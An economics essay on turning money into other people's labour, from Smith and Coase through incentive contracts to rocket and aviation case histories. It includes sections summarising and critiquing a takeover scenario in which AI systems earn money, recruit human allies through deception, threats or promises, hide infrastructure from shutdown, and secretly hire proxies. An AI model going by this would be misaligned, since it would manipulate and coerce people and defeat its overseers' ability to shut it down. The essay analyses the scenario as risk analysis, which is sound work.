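# Money as a means of turning decisions into other people's labour, and whether it would work for an AI

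## How payment puts other people to work

Money is an ordinary way to get strangers to do work. Someone who wants a roof mended or a drug tested can pay for it, and those who do the work may never learn the reason for it. The payer is whoever decides what work to commission and supplies the money, and the hired party is the employee, contractor or firm that does the work. Economists call them the "principal" and the "agent", which can be confusing because "agent" is now also the common word for software that plans and acts. Conversion means the whole process from holding money to having the intended work done.

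The classic account is in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Book I, chapter 5. Smith argued that under the division of labour, a man's own work supplies only a small part of what he uses, and other people's work supplies the rest. He is therefore rich or poor according to how much of that work he can command or afford to buy. Command over labour here means the amount of other people's work that a sum of money can obtain.

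Smith set this against a saying he took from Thomas Hobbes, that wealth is power. Smith replied that a man who inherits a fortune does not inherit any civil or military power with it, though the fortune may help him acquire both. The fortune immediately gives him the power of purchasing, "a certain command over all the labour" then in the market. Hobbes's own claim was more guarded than the saying. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he counted riches as power only when joined with liberality, because a generous rich man gains friends and servants, while riches without liberality expose their owner to envy, "as a prey". The two writers are therefore closer than Smith's reply suggests, since both thought a fortune gets other people to act only when its owner parts with some of it.

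What makes money so general an instrument is that the hired party can spend it on anything. Smith's butcher seldom carries his beef to the baker to swap it for bread. He sells it at the market for money, and then buys bread and beer with the money. The baker need not want beef, and by the same logic a payer need not own anything the hired party wants, know him, persuade him of a cause or share a single aim with him. (There are people who refuse certain work, or certain payers, at any price. For most ordinary work the money is enough.)

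### Four forms of conversion

The simplest way to pay for labour is to buy a finished task. The payer names a price and a result, such as a translated contract or a dug well, and leaves the method, hours and tools to the contractor. This works when the payer knows in advance what he wants and can recognise it on delivery.

An employer pays for someone's time and willingness to take direction, and decides over time what the work will be. The contract does not cover how hard or how well the employee works, as the economics textbook unit *The Firm* points out, so that remains largely up to the employee.

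An investor gives a firm money in return for a share of whatever is left after costs, and its managers choose the products, the staff and the daily tasks. He judges people and plans and may vote on a few large matters, but he decides almost nothing about any particular job. He gives up that control to get the use of an organisation whose managers already know how to hire and supervise.

Someone who endows a college, a hospital or a foundation gives up still more. The donor fixes a purpose, and officers whom the donor may never meet decide what it requires, often long after the donor's death. The money may also lose value. Smith described an Elizabethan statute that made colleges take a third of the rent on their leases in corn, or in money at the current price of corn. By his day that third commonly brought in nearly double what the other two thirds did, so the old money rents bought little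 more than a quarter of the corn they once had. The coins still contained almost the same weight of silver, but silver had lost value. An institution living wholly on rents fixed in coin would have kept its purpose and its nominal income but lost most of its command over labour.

### Why firms employ people at all

Coase (1937) observed in *The Nature of the Firm* that a workman who moves from department Y to department X within a firm goes "because he is ordered to do so", regardless of relative prices. This is puzzling because, if prices steer work to whoever does it best, it seems a payer could buy each finished task under a separate contract and never employ anyone.

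Coase's explanation is that using the market is itself costly. The payer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces these with a single contract, in which the worker agrees, for a certain pay, to obey directions "within certain limits". The contract states the limits but leaves out the details, which suits a payer who cannot yet say what they will need over the coming year. When signing, the worker may not mind which of several tasks they are given, while the payer will later care a great deal which one gets done. Coase noted that a contract with no limits would be voluntary slavery and, according to the legal authority he cited, void.

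The same reasoning explains why one giant firm does not employ everybody. As a firm takes on more transactions, its head runs them less well, puts people and materials to worse uses, and may have to pay more to attract them. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as making it on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise. Coase thought the telephone and the telegraph would tend to enlarge firms by making it cheaper to organise people at a distance. He added in a footnote that firms would shrink if an invention cut the cost of using the market by more than it cut the cost of organising. Software that finds, instructs and pays workers could likewise enlarge firms or shrink them, and Coase's theory alone is not enough to predict which.

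Coase argued that people guarantee others a reward all the time without having the power to direct their work. Contractors, for example, take a guaranteed sum for performing certain acts, and nobody directs them. He was answering the economist Frank Knight, who held that such arrangements would be rare. A payer who cannot give orders can therefore still get a good deal done.

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Herbert Simon (1951) modelled the choice between a sales contract and an employment contract. He worked out when a rational party would prefer employment and what limits the two sides would put on the employer's authority. Employment gives the employer the flexibility to choose the task late, and so to choose well, but he can abuse it by choosing the task that benefits him most and greatly harms the worker.

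Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Use and Abuse of Authority*, built that trade-off into a laboratory game played for real money. There were three tasks, which cost the worker 0, 40 and 130 points, and two equally likely states of the world, which became known only after the parties had signed. In the first state, task 1 earned the employer 160 and task 2 earned 80. In the second, task 1 earned 30 and task 2 earned 200. Task 3 always earned the employer the most (190 or 230), but it cost the worker so much that it was never the best choice for the pair. On these figures, a sales contract, which fixes the task beforehand, yields at best an average of 100 points after the worker's cost is subtracted from the employer's revenue. An employment contract yields 160 if the employer always orders the task that is best for the pair, but only 80 if he always orders task 3, so it is the better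 arrangement only if he doesn't exploit his authority too often.

Whether employers abused their power to choose the task depended on whether workers could recognise them. When identities changed at random from round to round, employers ordered the abusive task in about half of the cases, workers grew wary, and employment settled at about 40 percent of contracts. With fixed identities, abuse was much rarer and employment made up more than 80 percent of contracts. Promises by themselves did little, since employers announced in 98.2 percent of all employment offers that they would not impose the costly task. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that reputation causes the difference. But the experiment simplified the job, since workers could not shirk and the cost of every task was known.

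A newer theory emphasises the worker's availability rather than the employer's orders. Raith (2023) argues in *Employee or Contractor?* that a contractor can adapt as well as an employee can. A freelance computer specialist will also work on the database instead of the website if the client needs that this week. But the freelancer can refuse or ask for more money each time, whereas an employee has promised to turn up. In an earlier version of the theory, *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, Raith (2021) says that no work happens if a client and a contractor fail to agree, but the employer's order stands if an employer and an employee fail to agree.

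In Raith's model, no court will compel an employee to obey an order, and the employer's only sanction is dismissal. (Until 1875, employers in Britain could also have workers prosecuted for breach of contract.) The employee therefore obeys only if the job is worth keeping, so the wage must more than compensate him for the work. This premium falls as the two sides deal more often or care more about the future. According to James (2001), in *A Legal Basis for Workers as Agents*, common-law precedents also support a manager's authority over employees, even without a written formal contract.

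Raith also found a case in which employing someone is worse than paying for each task separately. If many people can do the same task and compete for it on the spot, the payer can post a low price and count on somebody to accept. Uber and the odd-job marketplace TaskRabbit work this way. The payer doesn't need a reputation as a good boss or a promise of work next month. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that the parties can write down exactly what action is being bought. That is nearly true of driving someone across town, but much less true of designing a bridge.

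### A million dollars in hours

At $25 an hour, one million dollars buys 40,000 hours of work, or 20 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. The payer could hire 20 people for one year, one person for 20 years, or 240 people for a month. If he invested the money and spent only a 4 percent yearly return, he could pay for 1,600 hours a year, or four fifths of one full-time worker, for as long as the return kept up with wages.

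These figures are upper limits, because they assume that recruitment is free and that workers already know what to do, do it properly, bring their own equipment and owe no tax. AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm*, a summary of Coase's article, lists several costs of buying in a market, including search and information, bargaining, keeping trade secrets, and policing and enforcement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recruitment, payroll tax, equipment and legal advice add $6 to each hour, and that one supervisor at $50 an hour oversees ten people, adding another $5. Each hour now costs $36, and the million buys about 27,800 hours, or just under 14 person-years. Hiring the 240 people for a month would cost more per hour, because the payer would have to find and instruct twelve times as many people for the same number of hours.

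Hours of work also differ in how much labour they contain. Smith wrote that an hour at a trade that took ten years to learn may contain more labour than a month of ordinary work, and that the market corrects for this only roughly, through haggling. He also thought that half an ounce of silver might buy more labour in Canton than a whole ounce in London. Someone who can hire anywhere over the internet can exploit such differences between places if they can judge the work from a distance.

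### Earning, holding and directing money

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, such as sending messages or payments. The question of whether such a system could put humans to work involves three separate abilities. It might earn money by doing something others pay for. It might hold money, which means having custody, or practical control, of the funds; with a cryptocurrency, custody is possession of the secret key that signs transfers. Or it might direct money that someone else owns, by giving instructions through a company's account or a payment service. That other party is the legal owner, the person or company that the law treats as owning the account, and is often also the operator, who deploys the AI agent and supplies its accounts and servers.

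Any of these can occur without the others. A trading program may earn a lot of money that all goes to its operator. A program with a cryptocurrency key may hold funds it didn't earn. Many people routinely direct other people's money. Simon observed in a later article, *Organizations and Markets* (1991), that most actors in a modern economy are employees, and that those who buy and sell all day are assumed to do so for the firm and not for themselves.

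Which of the three lay behind a $500 payment makes no difference to the plumber who receives it, so directing the money is enough to get a single job done. But the legal owner can later cut the budget or close the account, so an AI agent that only directs money can command labour for as long as the owner agrees or fails to notice.

The ways of turning money into labour also differ in what the payer needs. To buy a finished task, the payer needs a description, a price and a means of payment. An employer has to give sensible directions day after day, be trusted not to abuse its workers, and still be paying them next year. To invest or set up an endowment, the payer normally has to be a person or organisation that can own shares or sign a deed.

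### The steps of conversion

Whoever the payer is, the path from money to finished work has six steps.

1. Obtain funds. The payer earns, borrows or inherits them, raises them from investors, or gains authority over someone else's budget.
2. Find workers. This includes learning what the work should cost, the first of Coase's market costs, and reaching people who are able and willing to do it.
3. Agree terms. The two sides settle a price, together with either a result to deliver or the limits within which the worker will take orders. A payer who cannot say what he wants will get stuck here, or will buy the wrong thing.
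4. Check the work. The payer, or someone the payer trusts, has to be able to tell good work from bad. With a dug well this is easy, and with legal advice it may take a second lawyer.
5. Enforce. The payer can hold back money, end the relationship or go to court. An anonymous payer may have only the first two, and a payer who has paid in advance may have only the second.
6. Repeat. Each round has to leave money for the next one, and workers who were treated badly may not come back. An AI agent that pays one person for one errand has gone through the first five steps once. The founder of a large company has gone through them thousands of times, and long ago began paying other people to carry out steps two to five.

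## What economic theory says a payer can and cannot buy

A wage gives a worker a reason to do whatever gets him paid. Whether that is the work the payer intended depends on what the payer can see and what their contract covers. The payer often can't see how hard someone is trying, and may not know before hiring how good they are. Some of what the payer wants, such as courtesy or careful upkeep of a machine, may be impossible to measure. And eventually something will happen that the contract doesn't cover.

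### Paying for effort nobody can see

Suppose a payer hires someone to sell subscriptions. The payer sees only the sales, which depend partly on effort and partly on luck. On a flat salary, the salesman earns the same whether he tries or not. Pure commission gives him a strong reason to try, but his income then varies with luck, and he will want extra pay to accept that risk. Economists use the standard model to find the best mix of salary and commission.

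Output is effort e plus noise with mean zero and variance v. Each unit of output is worth 1 to the payer. Effort costs the worker c·e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. Pay is a fixed salary s plus a share b of output.

The worker also dislikes risk. Under the assumptions that Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, make about noise and preferences, a risky income is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance, where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. Only a share b of the luck reaches his pay, so the variance of his pay is b²·v. The contract is therefore worth this much to him:

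s + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·v/2

An extra unit of effort earns him b and costs him c·e. He stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c. The salary has no effect on how hard he works.

The payer expects to keep e − b·e − s. Adding the two sides together cancels the salary and the commission, which only move money between them, and leaves the joint surplus:

e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·v/2

A selfish payer wants this total to be as large as possible, because he can set the salary so that the worker is only just willing to sign, and keep the rest. Putting e = b/c into the total gives b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·v/2. This is largest where 1/c − b/c − r·b·v = 0, which gives

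b = 1/(1 + r·c·v)

At that share the surplus comes to b/(2c). The table shows what happens with c = 1 and r = 2.

| Variance v | Share b | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (best) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.8 (best) | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 (best) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

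When the variance v is 0.5, the best contract yields a surplus of 0.25, half of the possible 0.5, even though nobody has cheated. Paying the worker everything he produces is as bad as paying him a flat salary, because the risk he bears then cancels the whole gain. Cutting the variance to 0.125 lets the payer raise the worker's share to 0.8, and the surplus rises to 0.4.

A straight-line contract is harder to game than one with a threshold. Holmström (2018), in the slides for his Nobel lecture, recalls an example from the economist James Mirrlees in which punishing very rare failures very severely gets close to the ideal result, but over time such schemes invite gaming. A salesman with a bonus for reaching 100 sales by December can stop trying once he has 100, or once 100 is out of reach, whereas a commission gives him the same reason to sell every week.

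Holmström and Milgrom thought the model was best suited to pay that covers a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where profits build up from steady effort. It fits piece rates and commissions, but is a much weaker guide to paying for ten years of work on a new drug.

### Not knowing who is good

The payer in the model knows c, but real workers differ, and the payer often learns a worker's c only after hiring them. With v = 0.5 again and a share of 0.5, a good worker with c = 1 supplies effort of 0.5, while a poor one with c = 2, who finds the work twice as hard, supplies 0.25. If neither has any other offer, a salary of zero attracts only the good worker. The contract is then worth 0 to the good worker, who is just willing to take it, and −0.0625 to the poor one, who turns it down.

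But good workers usually have other offers. If the good worker can get 0.1 elsewhere, the payer has to add a salary of 0.1, which leads the poor worker to apply too. The payer would make 0.15 on the good worker and 0.025 on the poor one, and he can't tell them apart.

He could deter the poor worker by raising the share to 0.64, because the pay of anyone who takes the job would then depend more on luck and on their own output. But his profit on the good worker would fall to about 0.13. He would also need to know both values of c and the good worker's other offer, and a payer new to a field is unlikely to know any of these.

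### Work that is only partly measurable

Work that nobody can measure at all is a bigger problem for a payer than work that is measured with noise. Holmström and Milgrom start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach whatever was on the test. When a job has several parts, incentive pay affects how the worker divides his attention as well as how hard he works.

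Home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts commonly do. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a contractor will work a certain number of hours without any bonus. At a fixed price, he doesn't mind how he divides those hours between speed and care, so he can do what the homeowner wants. If he is offered a bonus for speed, he earns more by spending every hour on speed and none on care. If a careless job is worthless, the homeowner is better off offering no bonus. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the homeowner can measure speed exactly. Commercial buyers can use the bonus because they can also specify and check quality.

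Less extreme cases call for a weaker incentive. Suppose a teacher's two tasks are equally valuable, and each hour spent on the tested task makes further work on it harder and makes work on the other task harder by half as much. With the same c, r and v as before, the best share on the tested task falls from 0.5 to about 0.29 under Holmström and Milgrom's formula.

A payer can get round some of this by redesigning the job. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of splitting a teaching job in two, so that one teacher earns bonuses for mathematics scores alone and another does the rest for a plain salary. The payer can also forbid competing work. Holmström and Milgrom argue that a salesman on commission should be allowed more personal business in office hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives him a reason to work.

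Some field evidence supports the theory. Studies of electronics firms cited by Holmström and Milgrom found that how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales best predicted the use of an in-house sales force rather than independent representatives. In fast food, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. These patterns fit the theory but don't rule out others. For example, Holmström and Milgrom mention that homeowners often change the design halfway through a project, which would make a deadline bonus meaningless anyway.

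In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from models of performance pay alone to a broader view in which firms rely heavily on tools other than money. A payer can buy a subscription or have a well dug simply by posting a price. If he wants judgement or care, he often does better with a flat wage and a well-designed job, which means he has to manage people.

### What the contract leaves out

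A publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants another run, which the contract doesn't cover. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, use this case to explain what an owner owns. The contract gives the publisher specific rights, here to the agreed copies. Whoever owns the press makes any decision about it that the contract doesn't cover. Grossman and Hart call these powers residual rights of control, and they define ownership as the purchase of them.

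In their model, a worthwhile second run goes ahead whoever owns the press, because the two sides can bargain once the need is clear. But ownership affects who gets the gain, and therefore who is willing to invest beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that promoting the book costs the publisher 40 and leads to a second run that brings in 60 more than it costs to print. If the printer owns the press and they split the 60 evenly, the publisher gets back only 30 of his 40, so he doesn't promote the book. He would promote it if he owned the press and kept the whole 60.

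The drawback of buying the press is that the printing manager then has less reason to put effort into making it run well, since the new owner can take the benefit. The owner can't make a binding promise to step in only when it helps, because residual rights are the powers that nobody could list in advance. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, compares residual rights to any other good, in that there is a best way to allocate them, sometimes to one owner and sometimes to several.

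Grossman and Hart treat an employee and an outside contractor alike when the firm supplies all the tools and other assets. An insurance salesman who owns his client list is in a stronger position than one whose company owns it, whether he is an employee or a contractor. They also assume that each manager can see what the other has invested but can't prove it to a court, so better observation would not solve the problem unless the payer also had evidence that a judge would accept.

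### What changes if the payer is an AI agent

An AI agent could plausibly check work more cheaply than a human supervisor. It could read every support message or test every file a programmer delivers, at any hour. In the worked example, averaging four equally noisy, independent checks instead of using one cuts the variance from 0.5 to 0.125. That adds 0.15 to the surplus, so the three extra checks are worth making if each costs less than 0.05. Going from four checks to sixteen adds only 0.07 more.

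The checks need to be independent, because four checks by copies of the same model may share a mistake that averaging won't remove. If the luck is in the sales themselves, extra checks on the sales records won't help either, and the payer has to observe the effort directly. If the AI agent measures typing speed perfectly but doesn't measure helpfulness at all, Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning still points to a flat wage.

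An AI payer might gain more by making the work easier. Clear instructions, prompt answers and good software lower c. Halving c in the example, with the variance left at 0.5, raises the surplus from 0.25 to about 0.67, a bigger gain than the better monitoring brought.

Trust is likely to be a bigger problem for an AI payer than for a human one. If a worker doesn't mind risk but believes a promised bonus has only an 80 percent chance of arriving, a promised share of 0.5 is worth 0.4 to him, and he works accordingly. The payer has to promise 0.625 to get the original effort, and an honest payer then pays a quarter more in commission for the same work. Human payers face this problem too, but they can usually point to a company that the worker could sue. An AI agent has no standing in court, so the worker can't sue it, and it can't sue a worker who takes the money and disappears.

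Reputation can partly replace courts, but only if workers can recognise the payer, as in Bartling and colleagues' laboratory game. An AI agent may change its name, run as many copies or be replaced by a newer version, so workers may not know whom they are dealing with. It can rely on its operator's reputation, but then the operator is in effect making the promise. A smart contract, a program that releases funds when coded conditions are met, could make payment more credible, but only for work whose completion the program can verify.

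Residual rights are harder to replace. If the law treats the operator as the owner of the accounts and equipment, the operator decides everything the AI agent's instructions don't cover, including whether the AI agent keeps its budget. The operator may promise not to interfere, but Grossman and Hart's reason for distrusting such promises applies here.

Economists can use theory to identify constraints like these, but not to measure them. The values of c, r and v above are made up to make the arithmetic easy, and Grossman and Hart concede that parts of their own theory lack "quantitative completeness". From theory alone, one can argue that distrust will lose an AI payer some of the work, but one can't tell whether the loss will be 2 percent or 90 percent.

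### Karnofsky's argument about money and allies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity if they tried. Money is one step in the argument. He assumes that the systems coordinate with one another against humans, and sets aside the question of why they would try.

He begins with a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He supposes that training it takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds in total, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. The copies earn money through research and financial trading and use it to buy or rent more computers.

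The AIs would still need somewhere safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies by deception, by threats, or by sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. The AIs would give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Since everything would officially be human property, the authorities might struggle to detect the danger. In a footnote, he adds that an AI system could also sign an agreement digitally and send the money itself, by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

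It seems plausible that a system with those abilities could earn money, but Karnofsky may overstate how much. Hundreds of millions of new remote workers would push down the price of remote work, and trading profits shrink as more traders pursue the same opportunities. If rival companies run similar systems, those systems would compete from the first day. Karnofsky answers the objection that many different AI systems would check one another by saying that they wouldn't if they all cooperated. His argument therefore relies heavily on the coordination he assumed at the start.

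An AI system that holds property through allies faces the problem Grossman and Hart described. An ally who holds the deed to a server hall has the residual rights, and he can sell the building, demand a larger share or call the police. The AI system can't take him to court without revealing the arrangement. It can pay him more each month than he would gain by betraying it, much as an employer keeps a worker obedient with a job worth keeping. It can also threaten him. The payment or threat must be larger when the property is more valuable, because the ally then has more to gain from betrayal.

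Karnofsky calls his scenarios speculative and offers them as examples of how a takeover might work. These objections do little to weaken his case that a takeover is possible, because his scenarios require only a few loyal allies, not a large workforce. But they are little evidence of how easily AI systems could employ ordinary people at scale, as a founder does.

### Would AI labour make money more powerful?

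Some writers on advanced AI argue that even very rich people find it hard to buy the best talent. It takes talent to recognise talent, so a payer from outside a field often picks the wrong people. The best people are also scarce, and many of them care more about a mission or a discipline than about a higher salary. One example these writers give is SpaceX, which overtook the better-funded Blue Origin.

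The argument's next premise is that AI systems can do nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people. Once one AI researcher has proved capable, anyone with enough computing power can run copies of it, so the payer no longer has to search through thousands of unproven candidates. Competition between copies keeps the price low. An AI system will also work on dull problems without needing to believe they matter, at least within the limits of its safety training. Money would therefore buy results much more easily than it does now.

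Copying would solve a large part of the hidden-ability problem, since a payer who has tested one copy knows roughly what c is for the rest, though someone still has to run the test. Proponents concede that AI systems are hard to evaluate, and that even word of mouth may get worse at picking out the best ones. They think copying matters more, because every payer with enough money can hire a system that a breakthrough has already made famous. That may work for mathematics, where others can check the proofs, but it works less well for a product strategy whose quality shows only after five years. Multitask theory also applies to AI labour in one respect, because a developer who trains a system on a measurable score may get more of the score and less of what he wanted.

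Most payers would also have limited control over AI labour, because they would rent it from a company that can refuse a task, raise the price or withdraw the model. That company owns the model and the computers, so it keeps the residual rights, just as the printer kept the press. And if every rich payer can hire the same star researcher, hiring it gives none of them an advantage, and they will compete instead over computers, energy, land and licences.

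The argument also covers work bought from AI systems. A payer who can buy nearly everything from them has less need to hire people. An AI agent with funds would benefit in the same way, and would need humans mainly for work that requires a body or a legal signature. Until AI systems can do nearly all paid work, an AI payer still faces the original problem of recognising skilled people and persuading them to work for it.

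### The difficulty of spending money in secret

Early online discussions of AI risk included a story in which an AI system grows rich, perhaps by insider trading, and hires human proxies to buy equipment and gradually build up its influence. Sceptics replied that money is hard to use. They argued that nobody can simply build a huge company behind false identities or a front man, because running one takes practical knowledge, constant dealings with people and a lot of time. In their view, an AI system could not create a new Intel or Apple in a few years without its makers noticing. They added that its makers would be watching its goals, and that it couldn't lie to people who could inspect its algorithms.

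That last premise is less plausible now, because modern AI systems are neural networks with enormous numbers of learned values, and their developers can't simply read a plan out of them. The point about time is stronger, because software can draft a thousand business plans in a day, but customers, suppliers and builders still respond at human speed.

A larger payroll also makes secrecy harder to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on it has a 2 percent chance each year of discovering who the real payer is and reporting it. With 10 people, the chance that the secret lasts the year is about 82 percent. With 50 people it drops to 36 percent, and with 500 it is practically zero. Dividing the work so that nobody sees much of it would lower the 2 percent, but then fewer people would be able to notice and fix mistakes.

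The objection is much weaker for small purchases, since someone hired for an afternoon rarely asks who is ultimately paying. It doesn't apply when an AI agent openly spends its operator's budget under the operator's name, because the agent then needs no disguise. One of the sceptics suggested better financial transparency and auditing as a precaution, because they would be worth having even if no AI ever became rich.

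## What case histories and studies of founders and financiers show

Founders and financiers have left records of what they spent, whom they hired and what they got for it. Two of the best-known histories compare a rich backer with a poorer rival who wanted the same machine. Both are favourites of the writers mentioned above, who think the best talent is hard to buy.

### SpaceX and Blue Origin

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, started the rocket company Blue Origin in September 2000, when he had about $4.7 billion. Elon Musk started SpaceX in 2002 and put in about $100 million, more than half of what he had made from the sale of the payments company PayPal. Both men wanted to make spaceflight much cheaper by reusing rockets.

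In its first few years Blue Origin was more like a research group than a manufacturer. Its small staff looked into alternatives to chemical rockets before deciding to build a chemical rocket. SpaceX hired engineers to get a small rocket, Falcon 1, into orbit as soon as possible. It employed about 160 people by late 2005 and about 1,100 by 2010. Falcon 1 failed in 2006, 2007 and August 2008, which left Musk with enough money for roughly one more attempt. The fourth rocket reached orbit on 28 September 2008. That December NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station.

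| | SpaceX | Blue Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2002 | 2000 |
| Founder's money | About $100 million at the start | Over $500 million by 2014; about $1 billion a year by 2017 |
| First reached orbit | September 2008 | January 2025 |
| First landed an orbital booster | December 2015 | November 2025 |
| Staff, late 2024 | About 13,000 | About 11,000 |
| Orbital launches in 2025 | About 165 | 2 |

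Blue Origin was catching up in some respects by the start of 2026. The second flight of its large rocket, New Glenn, had sent two NASA probes on their way to Mars. In January 2026 the company paused its short tourist flights for at least two years to concentrate on a Moon lander, for which NASA had awarded it $3.4 billion in 2023. But it had reached orbit only twice, while SpaceX was launching about three times a week.

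SpaceX had a wealthy customer from its fifth year, so its success was not a case of a poor company beating a rich one. In August 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler to develop cargo vehicles, and promised each a fixed sum for every milestone it reached. SpaceX eventually collected $396 million. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, and NASA ended that agreement in October 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. NASA seems to have got good value from SpaceX. In 2011 it put the cost of developing the company's next rocket, Falcon 9, at about $300 million, and estimated that a traditional NASA programme would have spent nearly $4 billion.

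Blue Origin had plenty of staff, so it probably lacked something other than labour. It had no customer waiting for an orbital rocket on a fixed date, and no early orbital flights to learn from. Its founder, Bezos, ran Amazon until 2021 and usually gave Blue Origin only one day a week. (Musk's time was divided too, since he also ran Tesla from 2008.) An owner who can cover every loss doesn't have to choose between projects or ship anything by a certain date. But some of the slowness was deliberate. Bezos wanted to go step by step, and the company put tortoises on its coat of arms. His money also paid for the BE-4 engine, which now powers another company's rocket.

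Luck also played a part. Suppose each of the early Falcon launches had a one in three chance of success. Four attempts would then produce at least one success about 80 percent of the time, and in the other 20 percent SpaceX would probably have gone bankrupt in 2008. Other wealthy men failed at the same thing, including the Texas banker Andrew Beal, who closed his rocket company in 2000 after spending around $200 million. People compare SpaceX with Blue Origin because the contrast is striking, so the comparison can suggest what a well-funded project may lack, but not how often such projects lack it.

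### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

In 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model aircraft for more than half a mile. Two years later the US War Department gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a person, and the Smithsonian added about $20,000. He employed an engineer, Charles Manly, and a workshop of machinists.

Langley's team launched the aircraft, with Manly aboard, from a catapult on a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and it fell into the river both times. On 17 December, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds. They had spent about $1,000 from their bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio.

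The Wrights had realised that the hardest part was controlling the machine. They tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel in 1901 and made several hundred glides in 1902, so they were practised pilots before they fitted an engine. Langley enlarged a model that had flown without a pilot in calm air. His pilot had never flown anything, and the frame may have been too weak for the launch.

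Langley's money bought him an excellent engine. He first ordered a 12-horsepower engine from Stephen Balzer, a New York engine builder, who couldn't make it powerful enough. Manly then rebuilt it until it gave 52 horsepower, more than four times as much as the Wrights' engine, with a far better power-to-weight ratio. Langley knew how to specify and measure power and weight, but he could not have ordered a solution to the control problem because he hadn't recognised how serious it was.

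The $1,000 figure understates the Wrights' costs because it leaves out their own work. They paid their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, about 30 cents an hour. If each brother worked 1,000 hours a year for four years, a figure chosen for illustration, their time at Taylor's rate would add $2,400, and their total would still be less than a twentieth of Langley's. The brothers did the difficult thinking themselves and hired Taylor to build an engine to their requirements, so for the most part they were not turning money into other people's labour. Someone with money who could not do that thinking would have been in Langley's position, or a worse one.

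In December 1907 the US Army advertised for an aircraft that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour, with a bonus for extra speed. It accepted three bids, two of them lower than the Wrights', but only the Wrights delivered a working aircraft. They did so in 1909, and the Army paid them $25,000 plus a $5,000 bonus. The War Department had earlier paid Langley for an attempt and borne the loss itself. By 1907 it could specify the result it wanted and leave the risk to the bidders, but only because somebody had already shown that the result was possible.

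People long disputed how close Langley had come. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights in court over patents, got a modified version of Langley's machine into the air for short hops, and the Smithsonian presented this as proof that the original could have flown. It withdrew the claim in 1942. Whether or not the original could have flown, comparing only two projects can't separate the effect of Langley's method from his bad luck at the catapult.

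### How venture capitalists hold on to control

Financiers who back many projects have more chances to learn from failure, and their contracts record what they have learned. Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young companies and typically keep at least a fifth of the profits. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) obtained the contracts for 213 investments that 14 such firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. In a typical round, the investors committed $4.5 million and paid $3.6 million of it at the start.

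On average, the investors held about half the claim on the company's value, the founders about 30 percent, and employees and others the rest. Control was divided differently. Boards, which hire and fire the top managers, had six members on average. Investors held a majority of the seats in 25 percent of the rounds and founders in 14 percent. In the other 61 percent, neither side had a majority, and directors acceptable to both had the deciding votes.

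Many of these rights shifted with the company's performance. Investors had a majority of the votes in 53 percent of rounds if the founders met all their targets and stayed, and in 69 percent if they didn't. In one contract the investors took voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed figure. In another they gained three more board seats if the company's net worth fell too low, and in a third they got a majority on the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Founders could also gain, as when one received extra shares for hiring a head of sales and marketing.

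The investors also gave up power if things went very well. In 95 percent of rounds, their special shares turned into ordinary ones if the company sold shares to the public on good enough terms, which typically meant a price at least three times what the investors had paid. Tripling the money over four years is a return of about 31 percent a year. If the company failed, investors nearly always had a claim, ahead of the founders, to at least as much money as they had put in.

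Investors could also hold back money. In nearly 15 percent of rounds, the contract made some of the promised funds depend on later events, such as the completion of clinical tests, the approval of a patent or a new business plan. In two cases, investors paid only 5 percent at signing. Even when they released everything at once, most companies would soon need another round, so investors could end a project by declining to fund it further. Projects funded by an endowment or a self-funding billionaire have no such built-in stopping point.

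No court will force a founder to stay, so financiers used contracts to discourage leaving. In 41 percent of financing rounds, founders had to earn their shares over time and lost some if they left early. Contracts in about 70 percent of rounds barred founders from working for a competitor for a period after they left.

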